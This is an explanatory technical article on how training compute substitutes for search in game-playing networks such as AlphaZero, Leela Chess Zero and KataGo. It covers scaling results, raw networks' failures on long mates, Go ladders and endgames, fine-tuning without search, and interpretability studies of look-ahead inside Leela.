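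The best network size grew as training compute to the power of about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times as large and train on about 2.4 times as much data. If the Hex network in the first example scaled this way with a 34-fold increase in training compute, it would end up about nine times as large. One pass would then take as much compute as nine passes through the original network, so replacing the 64-node search would reduce compute during play by a factor of about seven instead of 64.

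In another Connect Four experiment, every player had the same amount of computation per move, so those with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, so better evaluations more than made up for the smaller search. The trend broke down for the largest networks, but it held up to larger network sizes when the budget per move was larger. The experiment left out players with fewer than two simulations per move, so it does not show what happens without any search.

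Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to end with few pieces left, so the same late positions come up often. In Oware, larger networks evaluated these endings better but the openings worse. The largest network learned the openings at first and later partly forgot them. Getting worse at openings hurt more than getting better at endings helped, because a short search can solve the endings without much help from the network, while good opening play depends on what the network has learned.

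The same study compared the value estimates of Connect Four networks with the results of perfect play. The estimates were most accurate in the positions that came up most often, even though a conventional solver took longest to solve those positions. This fits Jones's explanation that training spreads compute over a distribution of positions. A network may replace a very large search in a common opening and hardly any in a position that was rare in training, so a single figure for how much search a unit of training compute replaces averages over very different cases.

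### Close to perfect play

All these trends flatten as players approach perfect play. In Connect Four, the linear trend ended when the players came within about 10 points of a perfect solver. At that level, neither more training nor more search can improve play much, so two players can have almost the same rating even if one depends on search far more than the other.

A network that plays almost perfectly with search can still play imperfectly without it. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four policy networks on positions from random games, using a solver to find the best moves. Larger networks came closer to the solver's choices, but all remained far from them, and the smaller ones did worse than giving every legal move the same probability. The test is harsh, since random games produce odd positions and the solver counts only the quickest win as correct. Still, the largest networks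 played almost perfectly with 300 simulations, so the search must have been correcting many of their mistakes.

Jones's experiment leaves a similar gap. His fitted line for players that search 64 nodes reaches perfect play on the 9×9 board at about 1.6 × 10^16 training operations. If training replaces search at the Hex rate, a network without search would need about 5.6 × 10^17, several times more than his largest training runs used.

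### Estimates for chess and full-size Go

No program can yet play chess or full-size Go perfectly, so search can help much more in those games than in 9×9 Hex. Measuring how much search a given amount of training compute replaces in them would require networks trained with widely different amounts of compute, each rated with searches from one node upwards. Jones did this only for 9×9 Hex, and AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 Elo points between play with and without search comes from a single finished network.

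We can use rates from other experiments to calculate what it would take to close the known gaps. The results vary widely, as the table shows.

| Gap to close | Borrowed rate | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, about 20,000 simulations | Hex: tenfold training for fifteenfold search | 4,500 times the training compute |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2,130 points | Hex: 500 points per tenfold training | 18,000 times the training compute |
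| AlphaGo Zero, 2,130 points | Connect Four and Pentago: 220 points per tenfold training | 5 billion times the training compute |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2,130 points | Connect Four and Pentago: 350 points per tenfold network size | 1 million times the network size |
| Leela Chess Zero, 566 points (400 simulations) | Earlier Chessformers: 150 points per tenfold network size | 6,000 times the network size |

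The three estimates of training compute for AlphaGo Zero range from thousands to billions, so none of them is a usable forecast. The Hex, Connect Four and Pentago slopes also come from players that used search, and a raw network might have a different slope.

The chess estimate has a better basis because it uses the ratings of raw networks. However, it combines ratings from different tournaments and extrapolates to a factor of 6,000 from a trend that Monroe and Chalmers measured over only a fortyfold range of network sizes. If the estimate were right, enlarging the network would be a poor way to save computation in play, because a single pass through a network 6,000 times larger would take about 15 times as much computation as the 400 simulations it replaced.

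AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have used networks that were too small for their training budgets. Neumann and Gros calculate that networks up to 100 times larger could have become stronger with the same training compute, if the trend from Connect Four and Pentago held for Go, chess and shogi. They add that smaller networks choose moves faster.

Better designs and training methods can also make up for a lot of compute. At 150 points per tenfold increase, the 278-point lead of the largest Chessformer's policy network over the convolutional one equals the gain from using about 70 times as many parameters. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the former Google robotics researcher Eric Jang credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in the compute needed to train a very strong Go program, slightly more than the 34-fold increase that would replace a 64-node search in the Hex example.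 If training to a given strength takes a fortieth of the compute and the exchange rate stays the same, the savings in search make up for a larger training run after a fortieth as many moves.

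## Where raw networks still fall short of search, and why

Elo gaps average over whole games, and most moves in a game are routine. A raw network's failures are easier to study in positions where one move forces a win and the length of the winning line is known.

### Forced mates of different lengths

A position is a mate in three if the player to move can give checkmate by the third move, whatever the opponent does. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 191-million-parameter Chessformer, without search, on Lichess puzzles with mates in one to five. The network solved a puzzle only if, at each of the winner's turns in the solution, it chose a move that preserved the forced mate. Any such move counted as correct.

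| Mate in | Puzzles | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 4,465 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides each score by the one above it. This assumes that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the correct first move, which is only roughly true, but it helps to separate two reasons for the decline. Longer puzzles require more correct moves, so small error rates add up. This effect is weak here, since the network would solve 97 per cent of the mates in five if it found every move as reliably as it does in mates in two. Most of the decline occurs because the first move of a long mate is harder to find.

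Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the same network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They also assembled the puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used for mates in one to four. The network scored 99.6, 97.0, 89.0, 77.6 and 70.7 per cent on mates in one, two, three, four and five. The two tests gave similar results for mates in four but differed by almost 13 points for mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues excluded mates longer than five moves, which Lichess puts in the same category as mates in five, but this should have made their test easier. Different scoring methods may explain the gap. Accuracy clearly falls as mates get longer, but the size of the drop from mates in four to mates in five is uncertain.

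Long mates are hard for a network to absorb because the first move is correct only if every defence fails. If the defender has three replies at each turn, a mate in two has three lines to check, while a mate in five has 3⁴ = 81. Moving one pawn can create a defence that works, so two positions that look almost identical may require different moves. A learned pattern such as "sacrifice when the king has no way out" therefore becomes less reliable as the line gets longer.

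The network can also fail when the winning line is only one move long. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7 per cent. They suggest that the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving that pawn.

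### Wins that search finds and wins it misses

A search would correct the missed mate in one almost immediately. The queen move has a prior of 28.8 per cent, so the selection formula would pick it within about a dozen simulations, even if the other moves looked nearly winning. The search would then apply the rules and score the move as a win.

*Impartial Games* (2022) gives a similar example with a longer mate. Leela's network initially ranked the wrong move highest. The search switched to the winning move after 11 simulations and found the forced mate after 15.

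In another position from the same study, Leela had not found the winning sequence after more than a million simulations. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela analysed 60 million positions without finding a forced mate. The network gave the correct check a prior of 7.4 per cent and another move 15.8 per cent. The search then devoted 92.5 per cent of its effort to the other move and 7.4 per cent to the check.

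The low prior only partly explains why the search missed the mate, because 7.4 per cent of 60 million is still more than four million positions. The mating line includes a bishop sacrifice by a side that is behind in material, so its positions look bad until the mate appears. The value network's low estimates steered the search away before it reached the mate. A conventional alpha-beta search usually finds such mates quickly, because it examines forcing lines even when they look unpromising.

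Both studies are several years old, and Leela's networks have improved since.

### Ladders in Go

A ladder begins when a player tries to save a group of stones that has only one liberty (an adjacent empty point). The player extends the group to gain a second liberty, and the attacker immediately takes one away. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. But if the escaping player has a stone in the right place along the path, the group connects to it and gets away. Whether the first move of the ladder is good or disastrous can therefore depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

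In a Go ladder, every four moves, two by each player, shift the chase one point diagonally, so a ladder from one corner to the opposite corner takes about 60 moves. *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela's forum analysis of Leela Zero, gives the same figure. It distinguishes between a policy network that recognises without search whether a ladder works and a search that has to play the ladder out.

Like AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo had trouble with ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that this 2019 open reimplementation of AlphaZero's method "often mishandled" them.

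*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested how well simple classifiers could predict terms in human commentary from the numbers inside two Go networks. Of the four kinds of stone pattern it examined, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. They were easier to predict from the network trained by reinforcement learning than from the one trained to imitate human moves, which often misplayed ladders.

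A strong network can still develop specific machinery for ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 analysis of Leela Zero, identified a very small set of components that causally affect the network's judgement of ladders. This is evidence that the network does part of the ladder calculation internally, but it does not show how often the result is right.

These are mostly older results, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, no longer provides a clean test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that KataGo reads ladders with a separate handwritten routine and gives the result to the network as part of its input. Good ladder play by the raw network would therefore not show that it had absorbed this calculation from search.

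*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on a million games by strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks. The transformer blocks raised accuracy at recognising ladders from 59.2 to 80.0 per cent, but the network still misjudged about one ladder in five. Both networks were small and trained on human moves, so the figures do not apply to a large network trained on search results.

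Large circular groups are another weakness, and search does not reliably correct it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The opponent wins even when KataGo searches a very large number of positions. Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to a point already covered. If it adds up liberties this way, it could count the same ones twice. In 24 games played by this opponent, Ju and colleagues found that adding transformer blocks reduced the attack's estimated probability of success from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent.

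### Endgames with known perfect play

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test, because computers have solved them. A tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from the checkmates. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position already lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move gives the opponent a win. It repeats this until no more positions change, and the positions left over are draws. A tester can use the tablebase to identify mistakes with certainty, such as a move that turns a win into a draw, without relying on a stronger program's evaluation.

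Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to measure Leela Chess Zero's errors in endings with three and four pieces, counting the kings. They tested an intermediate and a strong version of the program, each as a raw policy network and with full search. This design separates mistakes that further training removes from those that only search removes. Haque's (2021) master's thesis of the same title extends the work to five pieces. It also relates the network's performance to the depth of the positions and their frequency in the sample, two quantities that other tests tend to conflate.

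Endings such as king and rook against king test a network differently from mating puzzles. The win can take 16 moves with best play, far longer than a mate in five, but the stronger side usually has many moves that keep the win, so a network can play well without calculating to the end. It must still make progress, because a player can preserve the win on every move and still shuffle back and forth until the game is drawn.

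These experiments predate the Chessformer, so their error rates would not describe it. The study by Miłosz and colleagues includes two endgames that test the newer network. In one, with eight pieces on the board, a rook move was the only mate among 24 legal moves. The network assigned it a probability of 68.7 per cent, enough to play it, but assigned 26.6 per cent to a rook check that did not mate. In the other, only a quiet pawn move won, and the network rated two losing captures higher. These are single examples, and the second comes from a selection of hard puzzles.

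### Too little computation in one pass

These failures could have three causes. A single pass through the network may do too little computation, the positions may be rare in training, or the training target may be better suited to guiding a search than to playing without one. More than one cause can apply to the same position.

A shortage of computation could explain why accuracy falls as mates get longer, since one pass does the same amount of arithmetic for every position. But the decline does not prove this. Longer mates are also rarer. Miłosz and colleagues could find only 4,465 puzzles with mates of exactly five moves, although they had 20,000 for each shorter length. And a hard limit on the number of steps would cause a sudden drop in accuracy at some length, unless the network recognised some of the longer mates as patterns.

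Giving the same trained network more computation is a better test. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, one-ply value play raised the Chessformer's puzzle score from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent, eliminating more than half of the failures without further training. A puzzle from Miłosz and colleagues illustrates how. A queen sacrifice forced mate in three, but the policy network ranked it third. When the researchers made each move on the board and evaluated the resulting position, the value output identified the win, giving the sacrifice an expected score of 100 per cent and no alternative more than 62.

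This comparison changes both the output and the amount of computation, so some of the improvement could come from the value output having a more suitable training target.

How information moves through the network also matters. A convolutional layer can pass information to the next point diagonally, so a ladder that crosses 15 diagonal steps needs at least 15 layers. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had 79, enough for the far corner to affect the first move, but the network still had to learn to carry the right signal along the right diagonal. Ju and colleagues improved ladder recognition with the same training games and the same number of blocks, which suggests that many of the convolutional network's errors came from a lack of suitable computation rather than a lack of examples. Adding layers alone may help much less, since Ruoss and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight layers when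 they kept the number of parameters fixed.

### Positions that are rare in training

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* measured the effect of missing data on a 270-million-parameter network trained to predict Stockfish's best move. The training set left out every position where a player had more pieces of one kind than they start with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square. Both can occur only after a pawn promotes. The excluded positions made up about 2.5 million of 528 million.

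| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Artificial boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules for moving pieces well enough to apply them almost everywhere, but the quality of its moves depended more on how familiar the position was. Its agreement with Stockfish nearly halved in the excluded kinds of position, though some of those disagreements may be harmless, because a player with an extra queen often has several ways to win. In puzzles, where usually only one move is good, its score was less than three points lower in the excluded positions. Unfamiliar material therefore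 did little harm when the tactic resembled those in the training data.

In a tournament of full standard chess games, the network finished 115 rating points above a weakened version of Stockfish (level 2). In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, it finished 124 points below the same version. The weakened Stockfish still searches, so unfamiliar openings affect it less. Against humans and programs on Lichess, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal, perhaps because human players also rely on familiar openings.

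This network learned from Stockfish rather than from MCTS, but a raw network trained on AlphaZero-style games has a similar problem when its mistakes lead to unfamiliar positions. Some positions are rare in its training data because search is good at avoiding them.

### A target made for guiding search

A policy network can be an excellent guide for search and still lose games on its own. Ranking the winning move second instead of first makes little difference to a search. If the leading move has a value of 0.5 and the winning move has a prior of 15 per cent, the search will try the winning move after about 11 simulations (with c = 1). The raw network always plays its top-ranked move, so it never tries the winning one.

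The Chessformer's failures often have this form. In their main test of 100,000 puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues examined 231,739 positions where the network had to find a move. It chose wrongly in 6,840, and in 71 per cent of those it ranked the correct move second. Even in mate-in-five puzzles, the network gave the correct moves a geometric mean probability of about 69 per cent (calculated from their figures).

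The way programs produce the search target adds to the mismatch. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela adds random noise at the root during self-play, as AlphaGo Zero does, and stops searching when further visits barely change the visit shares. Early stopping can end the search before a slowly improving move overtakes the leader. Both practices make sense for producing millions of training games, but they make the visit shares a less exact record of the best move. The same study found that a smaller Leela network sometimes favours the winning move in its middle layers and then drops it in the final ones.

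*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) argues that search prevents AlphaZero's policy network from learning to play optimally, because the network only has to be good enough for many simulations to produce a strong move. In a game where perfect play leads to a draw, AlphaZero quickly became strong with search, but its results dropped considerably when it sampled moves from the policy network instead. Sampling itself accounts for part of that drop. VISA-VIS, the study's modified training method, also played optimally with search but produced a much stronger policy network. Results with search therefore did not show how strong each network was without it.

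### Training the Chessformer for play without search

When Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer further on games without search, they used its own value output to judge each move:

advantage = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the expected score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Suppose the current position has a value of 0.55, and after a sacrifice the opponent's expected score is 0.05. The advantage of the sacrifice is (1 − 0.05) − 0.55 = 0.40, so training makes it more likely. When a move ends the game, the actual result replaces the estimate.

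Rewarding moves in this way can make a network settle on one move and stop trying others, so most versions added a bonus or a penalty to prevent this. An entropy bonus rewards the network for spreading probability over all legal moves, good or bad. The other methods penalise the new policy for differing from the original one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in one direction or the other.

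The direction of the divergence matters when the network abandons a move. Suppose the original policy gave three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the new one gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The forward divergence, which averages over the original probabilities, is 0.53, and the reverse divergence, which averages over the new ones, is 0.37. If the second move then falls to 0.001 and the first rises to 0.989, the forward divergence rises to 2.29 and the reverse to 0.65. The forward penalty therefore does more to keep the original network's candidate moves available.

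Each version trained for 2,000 steps. At every step, the network played one move in each of 1,024 games and then adjusted its weights once. In the versions marked "adaptive" in the table, self-play became less random when the value output predicted the result with high confidence. All tests used the network's top move.

| Version | All puzzles | Hardest puzzles | Mates in four | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
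| Original network | 93.9% | 60.0% | 77.2% | 0 |
| No penalty, adaptive | 94.1% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +9.8 |
| Entropy bonus, adaptive | 94.9% | 62.3% | 81.6% | −5.8 |
| Reverse penalty, adaptive | 94.8% | 62.7% | 81.3% | +16.2 |
| Forward penalty, adaptive | 94.9% | 62.7% | 81.4% | +11.7 |
| Forward penalty, fixed | 94.7% | 62.2% | 81.1% | +16.6 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | not reported | −258.0 |

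(The hardest puzzles are those that Lichess rates at 2400 or more. The Elo changes have margins of error of 8 to 9 points.)

Puzzle accuracy and playing strength did not improve together. The entropy bonus gave the highest puzzle accuracy of any self-play version but no gain in strength. Both kinds of divergence penalty improved strength by similar amounts. The version without a penalty also became slightly stronger, even though it ended up playing the same four-ply opening line 99.9 per cent of the time when it sampled its moves.

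Most of the improvement came from near misses. The adaptive version with the forward penalty corrected 1,595 of the original network's 6,840 wrong choices, or 23 per cent. The table combines its results with those of the adaptive version with the reverse penalty, which were almost the same.

| Original probability of the solution | Wrong choices | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
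| 5 to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15 to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The network had the same layers before and after its choices were corrected, and its weights had changed only slightly, so one pass must have provided enough computation to choose correctly in those positions. The earlier training had left the wrong move slightly ahead of the right one. But the experiment changed both the target and the positions, because the network now learned from games that it played without search. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the search target and how much came from practising in more relevant positions.

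The network trained on puzzle solutions nearly halved its errors on new puzzles without any added layers, but this may not be the even stronger evidence against a shortage of computation that it seems. Every puzzle contains a winning move, so a network can solve more of them by favouring sacrifices and checks whenever they look plausible. The solution was usually already the network's second choice, so a small shift towards such moves would solve many puzzles without better calculation. The same habit would weaken its play in ordinary positions, which fits the network's loss of playing strength, although Miłosz and colleagues attribute that loss more generally to training on positions that differ from those in its own games.

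### What 2,000 steps can establish

The self-play run used about two million positions, each only once. AlphaGo Zero trained on that many between two successive tests of a new network. Miłosz and colleagues also chose low learning rates, and most versions had a penalty for departing from the original policy. A run of this size can show that some mistakes are easy to correct, but not how strong the network could become without search, or that the remaining mistakes require more computation than one forward pass provides.

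The small Elo gain is also weak evidence about how much the search target contributes to the gap between raw networks and search. Even if the target caused much of the gap, 2,000 cautious training steps might recover only a little of it. The method has at least some room to improve the network. Its training signal comes from evaluating the position after one move, and the Chessformer's one-ply value play, which uses the same information directly, was 92 Elo points stronger than its policy network in the tournament by Monroe and colleagues. The best fine-tuned version gained less than a fifth of that, although the ratings come from different tournaments.

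Even that gain is uncertain, because Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once and so could not measure how much results vary between runs. The ranking of the best versions could easily change if they repeated the experiment.

More training steps would not automatically help the network find moves to which it gives a very low probability, because it learns about a move only by playing it and rarely plays these. None of the 390 solutions with a probability below 5 per cent became the network's first choice. The forward penalty does not help, because it protects only moves that were already promising under the original policy. Finding these solutions would require a stronger source of exploration, such as random noise or another search.

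## Evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks

In the puzzle where White can sacrifice a knight on g6, the raw network plays the sacrifice, which works only because of the rook move that follows. Researchers can't tell from this choice alone whether the network computed the rook move, so they have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass.

Leela's transformers suit this kind of study because they keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The policy output scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might likewise store later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, h4 would hold information about the rook's mate while the network is still computing White's first move.

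The researchers tested a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one, so they first trained it to ignore the earlier ones. This let them alter the board without inventing a matching history, and it did not weaken the network's play. They number White's and Black's moves in a single sequence, as later studies of the same network do. In the example, the knight sacrifice is the first move, Black's capture is the second, and the rook's mate is the third.

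### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a tiny network of 390,000 parameters to represent simple pattern recognition. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which favours puzzles with one obvious defence. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

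The filters favour sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The results therefore apply to hard tactics that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. But the filters select puzzles by difficulty and correct answers, not by anything inside the network, so they don't explain why one particular square matters.

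### Replacing the activations of one square

The first method, activation patching, compares two almost identical boards. To make the second board, the researchers add or remove a pawn or move another piece. They look for a change that cuts Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly affects the tiny network. They then rerun Leela on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move loses probability, that square held information the network needed at that layer.

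The measure of a patch's effect is the loss in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

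The important square changes during the forward pass. In the early layers it is the altered square, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers it is the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example. In the last layers it is g6, where the first move lands and where the policy output needs the information.

The second move's landing square had no comparable effect when it differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or a network that loses information about the capture may have no basis for rating the sacrifice lower.

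### Cutting connections between squares

If h4 holds information about the mate, attention has to carry it to g6, because attention is how a transformer moves information between squares. Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. The weight determines how much information moves from one square to the other.

When Jenner and colleagues patched whole attention heads instead of squares, one head in layer 12, called L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its largest weight connected the landing squares of the third and first moves. They then set this single weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, equivalent to a drop from 50 per cent to 18.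 Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the head cannot explain the result.

The connection matters less in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. There, zeroing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than zeroing the connection, so L12H12 may do something else in these puzzles. Most of the other effects were also weaker.

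Jenner and colleagues also looked for attention heads that might work out what a piece could do after the third move. They identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from the rook's landing square to any square except its starting square. The network could then still process the move itself but not its consequences. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue past the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

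### Reading the third move from the activations

The third method, probing, tests whether the activations identify the later move. A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from another network's activations. This one receives the landing square of the first move, t, and gives every square y a score for being the landing square of the third:

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t)) + c

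Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations for square y, U and V are learned matrices that compress each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The design imitates how L12H12 calculates its weights. The probe was trained on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested on the rest.

The probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time using Leela's activations after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15 per cent. That is above the less than 2 per cent expected from guessing among 64 squares, because an untrained network still carries the position through its layers and the probe can learn from that. Most of the 92 per cent must therefore come from what Leela learned in training. The puzzles contain only forced lines that Leela solves, so the probe would probably be less accurate in positions with several good continuations.

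A probe alone cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The patching and attention experiments provide evidence that it does, because interfering with the same square changes Leela's move. Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead along one line in many of these positions. They did not test whether it compares lines, and they do not fully describe how it finds the third move.

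### How far ahead the effect reaches

Cruz applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the winning side's third and fourth. He grouped the puzzles by where the pieces land, because the network's response varies greatly with the kind of sequence. The table shows how strongly the last of three consecutive moves affects the choice of the puzzle's first move.

| Player's move, reply, player's next move | Where they land | Effect of patching the last square |
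|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice, capture, move elsewhere | A, A, C | strong |
| Three unrelated squares | A, B, C | moderate |
| Move, reply, capture of the piece that replied | A, C, C | weak |

The same order holds for the first to third moves and for the third to fifth, and partly for the fifth to seventh. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate one for each. The attention head L12H12 is evidence for this, since in some puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square, and also to the third's. But for some patterns of squares, the head does not behave as Cruz's rule predicts.

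The seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz's description of a network that processes board states "up to seven moves ahead" is therefore true only in a weak sense. Raw networks still solve many mates in four, where the seventh move gives mate. So they may recognise the mate earlier in the line without representing the final move on its own square.

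Probes could also decode the opponent's second and fourth moves, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Either the network uses this information in a way that single-square patching misses, or it doesn't use it to choose the move.

### Tracing single moves through a larger network

The patching experiments show which squares matter, but little about what the activations on those squares represent. To investigate this in the 191-million-parameter Chessformer, Lin and colleagues trained substitutes for its layers. These reproduce each layer's output by combining features, patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. Each layer has 16,384 possible features for attention and another 16,384 for its other main component, but only 30 of each are active on any square.

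To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the positions where it was most active and then tested the interpretation with a rule. One feature, which responds to enemy knights, fitted its rule perfectly. Features for complicated tactics often fitted their rules only about 65 to 85 per cent of the time. To trace a move, they removed features one at a time, kept those with the largest effect on the move's probability, and linked them according to how they affected one another.

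One of their examples has the same combination as the g6 and h4 puzzle. Some features on g6 represent the pawn on h7 that can capture there. Features on h4 represent the rook's attack, and an attention feature in the last layer carries that information to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found in a different, smaller network, and adds an interpretation of the information.

In another position, the opponent threatens mate on h7 and the network moves a knight to defend that square. The features first mark h7 as a square the knight could defend, then pass this information to the square where the knight will land. The network seems to use the same kind of backward transfer for defence as for attack.

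The most thorough interventions concern the missed mate in one, where White's queen can capture on h7 but the network gives the move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. The queen needs support from a bishop on d3. Three features carry information about the bishop's control of h7 across the board, and cutting the connections they use lowered the move's probability to 23.4 per cent. Subtracting twice their contribution, which goes beyond removing them, lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues also copied a feature meaning "covered by the enemy rook" onto h7, which lowered the probability to 9.3 per cent.

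The last intervention explains the odd influence of White's pawn on g2. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6 per cent, almost as much as taking the pawn off the board did. With the pawn there, the network represents its queen as protected and its king as safe, and gives a higher probability to a more cautious move. Lin and colleagues call this "defensive fixation".

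These interventions involve attack and defence on the current board, so they are evidence of tactical calculation more than of look-ahead. The examples of look-ahead are single positions. The substitute layers are imperfect copies that explain as little as about 60 per cent of the variation in a layer's output, so a traced pathway can leave out part of the calculation.

### Whether the network compares lines

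Internal search requires following more than one line of play. To test for it, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible first moves, each leading to a clear reply and a clear third move. Leela had to assign each first move a probability of at least 30 per cent, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. He also excluded mates because the network seems to process them differently. These conditions reduced about four million puzzles to roughly 600.

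In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. The network must therefore hold information about how both lines continue, and both continuations affect its choice. However, the published results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line.

The network may still evaluate the lines separately. Its move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes B look worse raises the probability of A, even if no layer has compared the two. Consistent with separate evaluation, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line but not between the lines. However, Cruz found connections between the lines in a few handmade positions with two different mates.

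Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the larger network. They compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves in a position. On average, only about 13 were shared. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, only about 3 were shared, and removing a feature greatly affected later features for the same move but had very little effect on those for the other. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning.

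A network that evaluates two continuations side by side and picks the better-scoring one is performing a minimal form of internal search. MCTS also compares the opponent's possible replies within each line and uses early results to decide what to examine next. The experiments do not show the network doing either.

Cruz also says that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A learned pattern for sacrifices on g6 could include the rook's access to h4, and applying that pattern would put important information on h4, just as planning would. The network reuses one mechanism for the third and fifth moves, which is some evidence against a store of separate patterns, but a general pattern that it can apply more than once is hard to distinguish from a short calculation.

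### Reading a move from every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in its latest version (2026), traces how the choice of move develops across the layers of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Its method extends the "logit lens" from language model research. It switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result to the normal policy output. This gives a policy, or set of move probabilities, for each layer, and these policies then played one another in a tournament.

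| Last active layer (counting from 0) | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14, the full network | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 of the 1,917 points, or 60 per cent. The six layers before them add only 124.

These ratings may understate the work done in the middle layers. The policy output scores the knight move from the squares where it starts and ends, so it cannot use information that is still on h4. In the patching experiments, the importance of the third move's square peaks around layers 10 and 11, and L12H12 then moves the information to the first move's square. The ratings also start to rise steeply at layer 12, so part of the late gain may come from moving existing results to where the output can use them.

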